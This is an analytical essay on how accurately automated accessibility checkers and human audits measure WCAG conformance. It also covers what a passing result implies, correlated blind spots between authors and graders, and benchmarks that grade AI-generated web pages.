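WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, runs its checker WAVE on the home pages of the top million websites every February. It found detectable WCAG failures on 94.8% of these pages in 2025 (WebAIM, 2025) and 95.9% in 2026 (McSaveney, *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build*, 2026). The average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1 (WebAIM, *Tolerating Inaccessibility*, 2026).

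If at least one of the errors WAVE reports on each flagged page is real, then at least 95.9% of the scanned pages fail WCAG. That assumption is fairly safe for pages with many reported errors, because a page with 20 still fails if 19 are false alarms. It is less safe for pages with only one or two.

But the scan can't show how many of the remaining 4.1% conform, which could be most of them or almost none. For example, the home page Roselli audited had many failures, and WAVE found none of them. WebAIM itself says in its report that the true rate of conformance is "certainly lower" than the scan's results suggest. Another large survey, by HTTP Archive, has the same limitation. It runs Lighthouse, which uses axe-core, on 17 million sites a month, and HTTP Archive warns that a perfect score doesn't guarantee full accessibility.

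WebAIM also suggested a reason for the rise in 2026, writing that the trends "likely reflect" wider changes in web development, including more third-party frameworks and "automated or AI-assisted coding practices" (quoted in McSaveney). Gullo (2026) reports in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It* that many practitioners blame "vibe coding", which means generating a page from a prompt and publishing the output as it is.

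This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the scan doesn't test it, because WAVE inspects the finished page and doesn't detect who or what wrote the code. The rise is also smaller than some accounts imply, including Gullo's claim that it wiped out six years of progress. The yearly figures collected by Ott (2026) show a return to the level of 2024, when 95.9% of home pages also failed, compared with 98.1% in 2020.

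The average home page also grew, from 1,257 elements in 2025 to 1,437 in 2026, according to Cutmore (2026) in *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*. Errors per element fell slightly, from about 4.1% to 3.9%. WebAIM cautions against relying on this ratio, because developers can lower it by adding empty containers that help no one. Still, larger pages could explain the higher error count whether people or AI models wrote them. To separate the effect of AI authorship from that of page size, researchers would have to compare pages known to be AI-written with similar pages that people wrote in the same period.

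### Quick checks and full audits by governments

The EU's Web Accessibility Directive requires member states to monitor public-sector websites in two ways. *WAI-Tools Documentation of Pilot Monitoring*, by the Norwegian accessibility authority Uutilsynet, describes both. The in-depth method verifies whether a site satisfies all the requirements, and the simplified method looks for failures of some of them. The results show how much the two methods' findings differ, but they don't give a checker's recall because they come mostly from separate groups of sites.

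In Austria the simplified check is fully automatic and covers 13 criteria. The Austrian Research Promotion Agency (FFG), which collects the results, reports 343 simplified checks and 23 in-depth ones in 2024. The in-depth checks covered 49 WCAG criteria, and according to FFG's *In-depth checks websites*, no site met all of them in any year from 2022 to 2024. In 2024 the average site failed 20 criteria and the best sites failed 14. The automatic check could not have reported that many failures on any site, because it tests only 13 criteria. FFG says in a plain-language summary that the quick tests do not show whether a site complies with the rules.

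Ireland's simplified reviews are also fully automatic, so they don't measure how many pages conform. The size of the improvement they show depends on whether one counts error-free pages or errors. NDA's *Summary of Irelands Monitoring 2022 2024 EU Web Accessibility Directive* reports that the share of pages with no detected errors rose from 22.8% in October 2023 to 58.9% a year later. Over the same year, the average number of errors per site fell only 19%, from 5,209 to 4,200.

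Luxembourg scores sites by the share of criteria they meet. In SIP's *2023* (2024), a report from the government's press service, 93 simplified audits averaged 56%, close to the average for the full audits. The two methods could still find different failures on the same site. SIP's *2024* (2025) explains that a full audit covers about fifteen pages, and a criterion that fails on one page counts as failed on all of them. Even under this rule, SIP's own accessibility portal, one of the 16 sites that had a full audit in 2024, scored 100%.

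The UK has kept the two-tier system since leaving the EU, and its data are the most detailed. The Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) covers 1,151 simplified tests and 52 detailed ones. Ten sites had no issues in the simplified tests. None of the 52 sites given a detailed test was fully compliant, and auditors found an average of 53 issues per site.

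The British simplified test also includes manual checks. Auditors run axe, record only its severe or critical errors, and then tab through each page and zoom in. About 43% of the issues came under the five criteria tested mainly by tabbing and zooming: 2.1.1 Keyboard, 2.4.3 Focus Order, 2.4.7 Focus Visible, 1.4.4 Resize Text and 1.4.10 Reflow. The same five criteria account for only 10% of the issues in Deque's records. Quick manual checks therefore find many issues that an automated checker would miss.

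The counting rules also differ. The Government Digital Service counts repeated instances of a failure on one page as a single issue. Under that rule, contrast makes up 14% of the issues in the detailed tests, compared with 30% in Deque's records and 58% in WebAIM's 2025 scan, which counted every instance and included only what WAVE could detect.

The British and Deque data together give a rough estimate of axe-core's recall under the British rule. The ten most common criteria in the detailed tests account for 70% of the issues. If axe-core detected failures of each at the rate in Deque's records, the failures it found under those ten would make up 32% of all issues. The other criteria could add at most eight points, even if the remaining issues fell under the ones axe-core detects best. Its recall would therefore be between 32% and 40%, close to the 30% to 40% that the Government Digital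 Service cites as the usual estimate for checkers. The calculation is approximate because Deque measured detection rates on individual instances, and the rates may differ once repeats are merged. But it suggests that a checker with the same performance can find a majority of issues by Deque's count and a minority by the British one.

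## How reliable manual audits are as the standard

Recall on audited pages is calculated by treating the auditors' list of failures as correct. But auditors miss failures, report some that don't exist and often disagree with one another. An incomplete audit tends to make a checker look better than it is.

A clean report from a checker is also weak evidence that disabled people can use the page. The checker misses failures that an audit would find, the audit can be wrong about whether the page conforms, and a page that conforms can still be hard to use. Recall figures measure only the share of failures found by an audit that the checker also finds.

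### How often experts agree

W3C intended people to be able to test WCAG 2.0 reliably, by which it meant that at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators would agree on a result. To see whether they do, Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2012), in *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?*, recruited 25 experienced evaluators and 27 students who had taken 14 hours of accessibility classes. The evaluators worked alone, with their preferred tools, on four pages: a Facebook group, a film's page on IMDB, Bloomberg's home page and a *Scientific American* article. They rated each of the 61 criteria, including those at level AAA, as pass, fail or not applicable.

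On average, 73% of the experienced evaluators gave the most common rating. Only five of the 61 criteria reached 80% agreement on all four pages, and nine didn't reach it on any. The students agreed with one another as often as the experts did but made more mistakes. Experience mainly helped evaluators avoid false alarms.

Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2010), in *Testability and Validity of WCAG 2.0*, had already run a similar test with 22 experts and 27 non-experts. Experts missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were false alarms. For non-experts, the figures were 49% and 42%. In the 2012 study, experienced evaluators had an error rate of around 29%.

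The meaning of these error rates depends on how the researchers decided which problems were real. *Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations* (Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues, 2016) reports that the 2012 study treated the most common rating among the experienced evaluators as the correct one. An expert who noticed a real failure that most of the others missed was therefore marked wrong. The experts' accuracy (76%) is close to their agreement (73%) because the two are almost the same measurement. The study is good evidence that experts differ, but weaker evidence of how often they are wrong. Testing experts on a page with planted faults would measure their error rate better.

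In a post about the 2012 study, Brajnik and colleagues wrote that the result isn't "the deal breaker it may seem" for audits, since evaluators still agree about 70% of the time.

### How many evaluators an audit needs

If each evaluator misses a share *m* of the failures, and they miss them independently, then *k* evaluators who combine their lists will find

1 − *m*ᵏ

of the failures. With *m* at 32%, two evaluators would find 90% and three would find 97%. In practice the gain is smaller, partly because some failures are hard for everyone to spot. In the 2012 study, Brajnik and colleagues found that two experienced evaluators together caught at most 76% of the true problems, with 24% false positives. They still considered this the best option, and every other combination of independent audits did worse.

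Larger groups do worse because their false alarms add up. Suppose a page fails 10 of 38 criteria, and each evaluator finds seven of the ten and wrongly reports three others. If their errors are independent, five evaluators will together find nearly all ten failures but also report about 12 false ones, and ten evaluators will report about 19 false ones. In the 2012 study, the combined results of ten experienced evaluators were no better than those of two novices.

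The answer is different if only missed problems matter. In *The Expertise Effect on Web Accessibility Evaluation Methods*, Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2011) asked 19 experts and 57 non-experts to use the barrier walkthrough, a method that assesses a page for particular groups of users, such as blind people. Finding all the problems took three experts or 14 non-experts. Using two or three experienced evaluators for a reference audit therefore seems sensible, provided that someone checks any failure that only one of them reported.

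Discussion between evaluators helps only modestly. In the 2016 study, 20 students each audited a page alone, then worked in pairs to agree on a joint version. They found 57% of the true problems alone and 65% in pairs. In the 2012 study, merging the lists of two students who had not spoken to each other captured 78%. The pairs in the 2016 study tended to keep whatever either member had reported. They kept 17 of the 24 real failures that only one member had found, and 29 of the 47 false alarms that only one had raised. These students had similar training, so experts with different skills might gain more from discussion.

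### How a missed failure changes a checker's score

Suppose a page has 90 failures and a checker finds 30 of them, so its true recall is 33%. An auditor misses a third of the failures and lists the other 60. The checker's apparent recall then depends on how many of its 30 findings are also on the auditor's list:

| Checker's findings that the auditor also lists | Apparent recall |
|---|---|
| 30 | 50% |
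| 20 | 33% |
| 10 | 17% |

An auditor who runs a checker as part of the audit will usually list every real failure it reports, which gives the 50% in the top row. The checker's apparent recall then equals its true recall divided by the share of failures the auditor found. The score is accurate only if the auditor is equally likely to miss the failures the checker finds and the ones it doesn't.

An auditor's false alarms have the opposite effect. If a fifth of the auditor's entries are wrong, as in the 2010 study, the list grows from 60 to 75 and the apparent recall in the top row falls from 50% to 40%. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out, but they won't necessarily do so.

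Deque's figure of 57% may need the same correction. The company's records contain 125,716 issues that only the auditors found. If the auditors overlooked a third of the issues that axe-core missed, then axe-core missed about 188,600 issues and found 47% of the total.

Mishra and colleagues, who scored axe-core against professional audits of scholarly websites, may have found failures that the auditors missed. They also tested AI agents that operated each page to assess one criterion at a time, and the agents reported 53 failures that the audits didn't list. After reviewing the agents' reports, screenshots and logs, the researchers marked 27 of these as possible discoveries. If all 27 are real, the total rises from 78 failures to 105, and the auditors reported 74% of them. Axe-core's recall would fall from 36% to between 27% and 30%, depending on how many of its three reports that matched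 nothing in the audits are among the 27. However, the researchers did not inspect the saved pages directly, and no independent expert has confirmed the 27.

### Whether a few criteria cause the disagreement

Evaluators may disagree mostly about a few criteria that call for judgement, which would leave the audit a usable standard for the rest. The 2016 study gives some support for this. All 20 ratings of 1.1.1 Non-text Content matched the expert majority, as did 85% of those for 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value and 82% of those for contrast. The share that matched was only 35% for 2.4.7 Focus Visible, 10% for 3.3.1 Error Identification and 5% for 2.2.2 Pause, Stop, Hide, which covers moving content.

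The reply can be tested on the audits that Mishra and colleagues used. Of the 78 failures in those audits, 47 fall under six criteria that the students rated correctly at least 70% of the time: text alternatives, contrast, keyboard access, keyboard traps, focus order, and name, role and value. Axe-core found 18 of the 47, or 38%, close to its 36% for all 78. The contested criteria therefore don't explain the gap between the checker and the audits.

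This comparison is limited because the correct rating in the students' test appears to have been a pass for the three criteria on keyboard use and focus order. The students' scores on these criteria show how often they avoided a false alarm, but not how often they would have missed a real keyboard failure.

The disagreement is also more widespread than the reply suggests. In the 2012 study, 47 of the 61 criteria reached 80% agreement on some pages and not on others, so whether evaluators agreed depended on the page as well as the criterion. *On the Testability of WCAG 2.0 for Beginners* describes an experiment in which 17 students rated their host university's home page, and only eight of the 25 level A criteria reached 80% agreement.

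The students' comments in the 2016 study suggest that auditors also disagree for more ordinary reasons than differences in judgement. Some students marked 3.2.3 Consistent Navigation as not applicable because they had only one page to assess, while others looked at neighbouring pages. Students were also unsure whether 2.2.2 applied to banner adverts. Different browsers marked the keyboard focus differently, and some students overlooked a small form for entering an email address. Auditors can prevent much of this by agreeing on the scope and the browsers beforehand. W3C says its evaluation methodology is meant to help evaluators get more comparable results.

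Evaluators can also agree that a page fails a criterion but disagree about what is wrong with the page. All 20 ratings of 1.1.1 were fails, but one student may have meant a missing text alternative and another a wrong one. The researchers couldn't match the individual images that different students reported. A benchmark that counts separate failures needs evaluators to agree on the individual failures, which these studies didn't measure.

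### From a clean audit to conformance

Auditors are better at showing that a page fails than at showing that it conforms. If a page has a single failure, an auditor who misses 32% of failures has a 32% chance of declaring that the page conforms. If the page has four separate failures, the chance of missing them all is about 1%.

False alarms can make a conforming page fail an audit. Suppose an auditor is wrong about only 2% of the criteria that a page meets. A page that meets all 55 A and AA criteria then has about a 33% chance (0.98⁵⁵) of a clean report. This calculation assumes that the auditor's errors are independent, which they probably aren't, but it shows why one audit is weak evidence of whether a page fully conforms.

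W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) acknowledges that page-by-page verification is hard to apply to some websites and web applications.

### From conformance to use

Even a perfect audit would show only whether a page meets WCAG. In *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (2012), Power, Freire and colleagues watched 32 blind people use 16 websites with screen readers to find out how much of their experience WCAG covers. Ten of them tried each site, doing two or three tasks such as booking concert tickets or finding council tax information. They described what they were doing as they went and rated how serious each problem was.

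The participants ran into 1,383 problems, counting repeats, and WCAG 2.0 had a directly relevant criterion for 50.4% of them. The largest groups with no relevant criterion concerned content that wasn't where participants expected it. In 88 cases they followed a link and the information was missing, and in 99 they eventually found it somewhere surprising. Other uncovered problems included slow pages and broken links.

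Another 8.4% of all problems occurred on pages that did meet the relevant criterion. In 41 cases, people couldn't tell where a link would take them even though the page satisfied the criterion on link purpose. In 16 cases, a site provided a text description of a video, which was enough for level A, but the participants wanted an audio description.

Power and colleagues also compared sites that conformed with sites that didn't, and found no significant difference in the number of problems. This is weaker evidence against WCAG than it sounds, because a test on only 16 sites can easily miss a real difference. By the counts in their table, the seven sites that conformed, or that missed level A by a single failure, averaged 59 problems each, while the other nine averaged 108. The researchers had also classified each site by its home page alone. Sites that violated more criteria did tend to cause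 more problems (a correlation of 0.54, leaving out one extreme site), but the number of violation instances showed no such relationship.

One objection is that misplaced content and broken links are usability problems, which sighted people have too. Power and colleagues answer that blind people rate these shared problems as more severe, and that WCAG already includes some usability requirements, such as helping users identify errors. The distinction between accessibility and usability is partly a matter of definition, and a standard can't easily specify where every visitor will expect to find something. But the objection doesn't apply to the 8.4% of problems that occurred even though the page met the relevant criterion.

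The study used WCAG 2.0 and Internet Explorer 8 and included only blind people, so the 50.4% figure may not hold for the current version of WCAG or for people with other disabilities. Earlier research also found large gaps in WCAG 1.0. Power and colleagues cite a 2004 investigation by Britain's Disability Rights Commission, in which disabled people carried out 913 tasks on 100 websites and WCAG 1.0 didn't cover 45% of the problems they reported.

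*A Systematic Mapping of Accessibility Problems Encountered on Websites and Mobile Apps* (Mateus, Silva and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 38 studies that focused on people with visual impairments. Automated tools covered less than 40% of the types of problem found on websites and less than 20% of those in mobile apps. Experts covered more of the problems that users had, but a significant share appeared only in studies with users.

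Mateus, Souza and Freire (2023), in *Accessibility of Mobile Apps for Visually Impaired Users*, compared user tests, manual inspections and automated tools on the same two Brazilian apps. In the user tests, nine people with visual impairments encountered 189 problems. Both these tests and inspections by ten specialists in human-computer interaction found a wider range of problems than the automated tools did. The 17 developers and software testers who inspected the apps got different results from the specialists, so the results of an audit depend on who does it as well as on the method.

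## What a passing grade implies: the arithmetic of partial checkers

When a checker finds no faults on a page, the number that remain depends on what the checker can detect and which mistakes the author tends to make. The tests and audits described so far mostly measured what checkers can detect, so they are not enough on their own to show what a pass means.

Let *mᵢ* be the average number of faults of type *i* that an author leaves on a page, and *dᵢ* the chance that the checker detects a fault of that type. The average page then has Σ *mᵢ* faults, of which the checker reports Σ *mᵢdᵢ*, so

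recall = Σ mᵢdᵢ / Σ mᵢ

This is the same weighted average as in the tests with planted faults, except that the author now sets the weights. A recall figure therefore depends on both the checker and the author.

### Same checker, different author

Suppose human-written pages contain 100 faults, of which 57 are of kinds that the checker always detects (visible) and 43 are of kinds that it never detects (hidden). The checker's recall is 57%. Now suppose a model writes the same pages, avoiding four-fifths of the visible faults but making as many hidden ones as people do. That leaves 11 visible and 43 hidden faults, so the checker's recall falls to 11/54, or about 20%.

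The number of faults has fallen by 46%, but the number the checker reports has fallen by about 80%. If both authors fix everything the checker reports, each set of pages gets a clean report but still contains 43 faults. Recall would drop further, to about 12%, if the model avoided nine-tenths of the visible faults. Low recall on a model's pages can therefore be a sign that the model has improved.

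The mix of faults can change which of two methods is better. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) used data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Students learned to find faults either by reading the code or by testing the program, then examined two programs with eight planted faults each. A quarter of the faults were in code that handled labels for train routes.

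| Fault | Missed by reading | Missed by testing |
|---|---|---|
| In code for route labels | 70.4% | 29.2% |
| Elsewhere | 33.3% | 54.6% |

On this mix, reading missed 42.6% of the faults and testing missed 48.3%, so reading was the better method. If half of the faults had involved route labels, and each method's miss rate for each kind of fault had stayed the same, reading would have missed 51.9% and testing 41.9%. Testing becomes the better method once route labels account for more than about 34% of the faults.

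The formula assumes that the chance of detecting a fault doesn't depend on how many others are present. This is reasonable for a rule-based checker, which applies each rule to every relevant element, but the assumption can fail badly for a language model. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B found 70% of the security vulnerabilities in C files with one each, but only 15% in files with nine. Such a grader's recall depends on how many faults an author makes as well as on their types.

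### How many passing pages are free of faults

Suppose an author's pages have two hidden faults each on average, and that these faults occur at random, independently of one another and of the visible ones. The number of hidden faults on a page then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* faults, when the average is λ, is

λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

For *k* = 0 and λ = 2 this gives e^(−2), or about 13.5%. A pass shows only that the page has no visible faults, so under these assumptions it doesn't change the probability of hidden ones. About 13.5% of passing pages have no hidden faults, the same share as among all pages.

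If a checker detects some types of fault only part of the time, λ becomes the average number of faults per page that it misses, Σ *mᵢ*(1 − *dᵢ*). The share of passing pages with no faults falls quickly as this number rises:

| Average missed faults per page | Passing pages with no faults |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 13.5% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

This table doesn't include the checker's recall. A checker that finds 90% of the faults on pages with 20 each misses two per page, and so does one that finds half of the faults on pages with four each, which means a pass from either is equally informative.

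A pass is still some evidence about the page as a whole. If the pages also had an average of three faults each that the checker can detect, only 0.7% of all pages (e^(−5)) would have no faults of either kind, compared with 13.5% of those that pass. But all of that gain comes from ruling out the detectable faults.

### When a pass is good evidence

Visible and hidden faults probably don't occur independently. A developer who forgets text alternatives may well forget keyboard access too. If the two kinds occur together, a pass suggests that the developer was careful and left fewer hidden faults.

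In a set of 2,000 pages, careful authors might write 1,000, with an average of 0.2 visible and 0.2 hidden faults each, and careless authors the other 1,000, with an average of four visible and 3.8 hidden. The average across all 2,000 pages is still two hidden faults. About 819 of the careful authors' pages pass the checker, but only 18 of the careless authors' pages do. Of the 837 pages that pass, 80% have no hidden faults, compared with 42% of all 2,000. The checker detects no hidden faults, but a pass makes them less likely because nearly all the passing pages come from careful authors.

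This no longer holds once authors use the checker to decide what to fix. If everyone runs it before publishing and fixes whatever it reports, all 2,000 pages pass, and the share of passing pages without hidden faults drops from 80% to 42%. If only the careless authors do so, the share is 38%, and a failing page is less likely to have hidden faults than a passing one, because only careful authors still publish pages with visible faults.

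These figures assume that every repair fixes the fault. An author can also remove a fault from the checker's report without fixing it, for instance by adding `alt="image"` to a picture that had no text alternative. If a third of the repairs to the 57 visible faults in the first example were of this kind, the clean pages would contain 62 faults instead of 43.

Programming tests support the idea that a pass means less from a weaker author. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) compared language models on problems with both a standard set of tests and a more extensive one. Code by weaker models more often passed the standard tests but failed the extensive ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed the link between a model's accuracy and its rate of wrong passes on three collections of problems. Neither result concerns web pages. Auditing a sample of each author's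 passing pages would show whether the same is true of accessibility.

Generating many answers and keeping one that passes is another way of optimizing for the grader. Suppose a weak model writes correct code 30% of the time and wrong code that passes the tests 20% of the time. If it retries until an answer passes, that answer will be correct 60% of the time (30 of every 50 passing answers). More attempts make a pass more likely but never raise that 60%. A stronger model that is right 65% of the time on its first attempt would still be correct more often, however many times the weak model tried.

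Training a model on a checker's score changes which faults the model makes, so the checker's measured accuracy can change during training even if the checker stays the same. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) measured graders' accuracy on the output of the models being trained with them, and cautions that such figures don't compare the graders on a fixed set of answers.

### Ranking authors with a weak checker

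A checker can miss most faults and still rank authors correctly. If its recall is 20% for every author, someone who leaves 200 faults will get about 40 reports and someone who leaves 100 will get about 20, which preserves both the order and the ratio. This holds even if the authors make different faults, as long as the checker finds the same share of each author's total.

When recall differs between authors, the order survives only if the difference in recall is smaller than the difference in faults. Compare the model from the first example, which left 11 visible and 43 hidden faults, with a second model that leaves 20 of each:

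| Author | Visible faults | Hidden faults | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57 | 43 | 100 | 57% |
| First model | 11 | 43 | 54 | 20% |
| Second model | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |

The checker correctly ranks both models ahead of people but overstates the first model's lead. It reports five times as many faults for people as for that model, although people made fewer than twice as many. It also wrongly ranks the second model behind the first, because the second made fewer faults in total but more of the kind the checker detects.

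This matters most when comparing models whose developers have put different amounts of work into what checkers report. Auditing a sample of each author's pages can correct for it. Dividing the number of reports by the recall measured on that author's sample gives an estimate of the true number of faults. With 11 reports and a recall of 20%, the estimate is 55.

Low recall also makes comparisons noisier, even when it is the same for every model. A checker that finds 20% of 54 faults will report about 11, and chance alone could easily move that count by three, or about 30%, in either direction. At a recall of 57%, the same pages would produce about 31 reports, and the equivalent variation would be 18%. A benchmark with a weak checker therefore needs more pages to distinguish two models that perform similarly.

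### Combining graders

If one grader misses 44% of the faults and another misses 49%, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that both will miss about 22%. That is right only if the faults one grader misses are no harder than average for the other. Littlewood and colleagues show that, in general,

share missed by both = (share A misses × share B misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the faults that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. In one of the two signalling programs, reading missed 44.0% of the planted faults and testing missed 49.3%. A reader and a tester together would miss 17.9%, fewer than the 21.7% that independence predicts, because they tended to miss different faults. For example, testing missed one fault 94% of the time, while reading missed it only 15% of the time.

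Repeating the same method finds fewer faults than multiplying miss rates predicts, unless every fault is equally hard to find. Two people reading that program separately would together miss 25.3% of the faults, not the predicted 19% or so, because some faults are hard for everyone to find, as in accessibility audits. A rule-based checker is the extreme case, since a second run on the same page finds nothing new.

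The overlap between two graders' reports can also be used to estimate how many faults neither of them found. Biologists call the method capture–recapture and use it to count animals. Suppose grader A finds 40 faults and grader B finds 30, with 20 in common. B has found 20 of A's 40, which suggests that B finds about half of all faults. If B's 30 are half of the total, the page has 60. In symbols,

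N = (number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 50 different faults, so the method estimates that ten remain.

Now suppose the page also has 40 keyboard faults that neither grader can detect. The true total is 100, but the counts are still 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate is still 60. The graders together found 50 faults, which is 83% of the estimate but only half of the true total. The review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains, for counts of patients, that positive dependence between two sources makes the estimate too low and negative dependence makes it too high. Assessing the dependence requires a third source, but a third grader with the same blind spot wouldn't reveal the keyboard faults.

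False alarms push the estimate up. If A also reported ten faults that don't exist, and B reported none of them, the formula would give 50 × 30 / 20, or 75.

In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated inspections of a document with 30 defects to measure the size of the error. In one scenario, two skilled inspectors each had a 72% chance of finding any given defect, and the usual formula's estimate was 3% too low. When two-thirds of the defects were hard, with only an 8% chance of detection, the typical estimate was 57% too low, or about 13 defects instead of 30. The simulated inspectors worked independently in both cases, so the bias arose because the same defects were hard for both.

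They still found the method useful, because a team often needs to know only whether to inspect a document again, and a rough estimate may be enough for that. Chapman's variant of the formula, which also works when the two lists have nothing in common, led to better decisions overall than never inspecting again. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, however, concludes that no model is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors and that the estimates are substantially too low.

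Mishra and colleagues tested axe-core against audits of scholarly websites. The auditors reported 78 failures and axe-core reported 31, with 28 in common. If all the reports were correct, the capture–recapture formula gives a total of 78 × 31 / 28, or about 86. The total could be as high as 105 if the AI agents' extra findings are real. The auditors also used axe, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. A capture–recapture figure is therefore safer as a rough minimum than as a count.

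### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Programmers also share blind spots. Engineers have long hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, all the versions are run, and the majority answer is used. Some have also proposed grading programs automatically by accepting a program's output whenever a second, independently written program agrees with it. Both methods depend on the versions failing independently.

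Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

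Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 tests with multiple failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was about ten times higher, which chance can't plausibly explain.

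About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, the specification required a test of whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to do this is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its results. Programmers at different universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

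Knight and Leveson had tested one small application with student programmers, so they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works. Supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately.

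In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with an expected 115. Many calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them, which isn't always the same one.

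Voting still helped, because a majority vote removes mistakes that only one program makes. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 tests and accounted for more than half of all individual failures. But voting doesn't remove mistakes that most of the programs in a group share, and the worst groups of three failed 419 tests, almost as many as a typical faulty program.

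Using several copies of one model gives even less protection. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs written by twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain expected if their failures were independent, but only 27% when all three came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

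Part of this correlation would appear even if the models had nothing in common, because all programs tend to fail the harder tests. Nogueira and colleagues analysed boundary cases separately to reduce this effect. The reason for the overlap doesn't matter to anyone relying on a vote, though.

### Where the blind spots of author and grader overlap

An author's blind spot is a type of fault that the author tends to make without noticing. Such faults survive when they also fall in the grader's blind spot, but either blind spot alone does little harm. A contrast error on every page is easy to remove if the checker reports it every time, and a checker's inability to detect keyboard traps doesn't matter on pages by an author who never creates them.

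After the author has fixed everything reported, the average number of faults left on a page is Σ *mᵢ*(1 − *dᵢ*). An invented author and checker show how unevenly the types contribute:

| Fault | Made per 100 pages | Chance of detection | Left after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with too little contrast | 60 | 95% | 3 |
| Images without a text alternative | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Images with the wrong text alternative | 20 | 0% | 20 |
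| Keyboard traps | 1 | 0% | 1 |

The checker here misses two kinds of fault entirely, but one of them accounts for 20 of the 24 faults that remain. A new rule for keyboard traps would remove only one fault. For another author, who builds custom menus and leaves 30 traps per 100 pages, the same rule would help more than any other improvement. Developers can't tell which of a checker's gaps to fix first without auditing pages by the authors whose work it will grade.

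Knight and Leveson raised the possibility that ordinary testing leaves behind a higher proportion of the faults that programmers have in common. A compiler or a test may catch most one-off slips, but whoever writes the tests may share a misconception that many programmers hold. The faults left after testing would then be the ones that a second opinion is least likely to catch.

The overlap can be severe when the same model writes both the code and its tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that when a model wrote tests after producing faulty code, the tests detected only 14% of the faults, significantly fewer than tests it generated independently. The tests repeated the code's errors, so the faulty code passed.

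But tests written by a model aren't always worse at grading code that a model also wrote. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that test suites written by language models missed bugs in human-written code far more often than bugs in model-written code. It attributes this to tests that focus on the mistakes models typically make and neglect human ones, such as integer overflows. The comparison may overstate how well the tests do on model-written code, because it doesn't count bugs there that no test has ever exposed. Even so, a test suite that does well on one author's code may do much worse on another's, and knowing that a model wrote both the code and the tests isn't enough to predict which faults the tests will miss.

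## Benchmarks that grade AI-generated pages with a checker

In most benchmarks of AI-written web pages, researchers ask models to build pages without mentioning accessibility, run a checker on the pages and rank the models by its results. These benchmarks are good evidence that models write pages that fail WCAG, but much weaker evidence about the pages that pass or about which model is best. Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report*, from May 2026, adds its own tests to axe-core's, and its totals imply that at least 78% of the pages that passed axe-core's tests failed one of the added tests.

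### A ranking based on axe-core alone

The GAAD Foundation, which promotes Global Accessibility Awareness Day, launched the AI Model Accessibility Checker (AIMAC) in 2025 with the software company ServiceNow. AIMAC ranks 37 models. Each model builds one page in each of 28 categories, such as sports and government. AIMAC then opens the pages in a browser and runs axe-core on them. The prompts are public, but some of their details vary at random so that developers can't train a model to memorise them.

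The result is a score called debt, for which lower is better. Axe-core grades its violations by impact, and AIMAC counts only the critical ones, such as a button without a name, and the serious ones, such as text with too little contrast. Each type of issue on a page adds

w × (1 + k log₂ N)

where N is the number of times the issue occurs. The weight w is 5 for critical issues and 2 for serious ones. The factor k, which limits the effect of repeats, is 0.75 for critical issues, 0.5 for serious ones and 0.33 for contrast. A model's overall score is the median for its 28 pages.

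AIMAC's *Government* page lists 22 failures for GPT 5.2 and three for GPT 5.2 Codex, yet Codex's page ranks well below GPT 5.2's. GPT 5.2's failures were all serious. If all of them are contrast errors, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 0.33 × log₂ 22), or 4.94, which is the published score. Codex had one critical failure, which adds 5, and two serious ones, which add 2 × 1.33 if they are both contrast errors. The total is 7.66, which also matches the published score.

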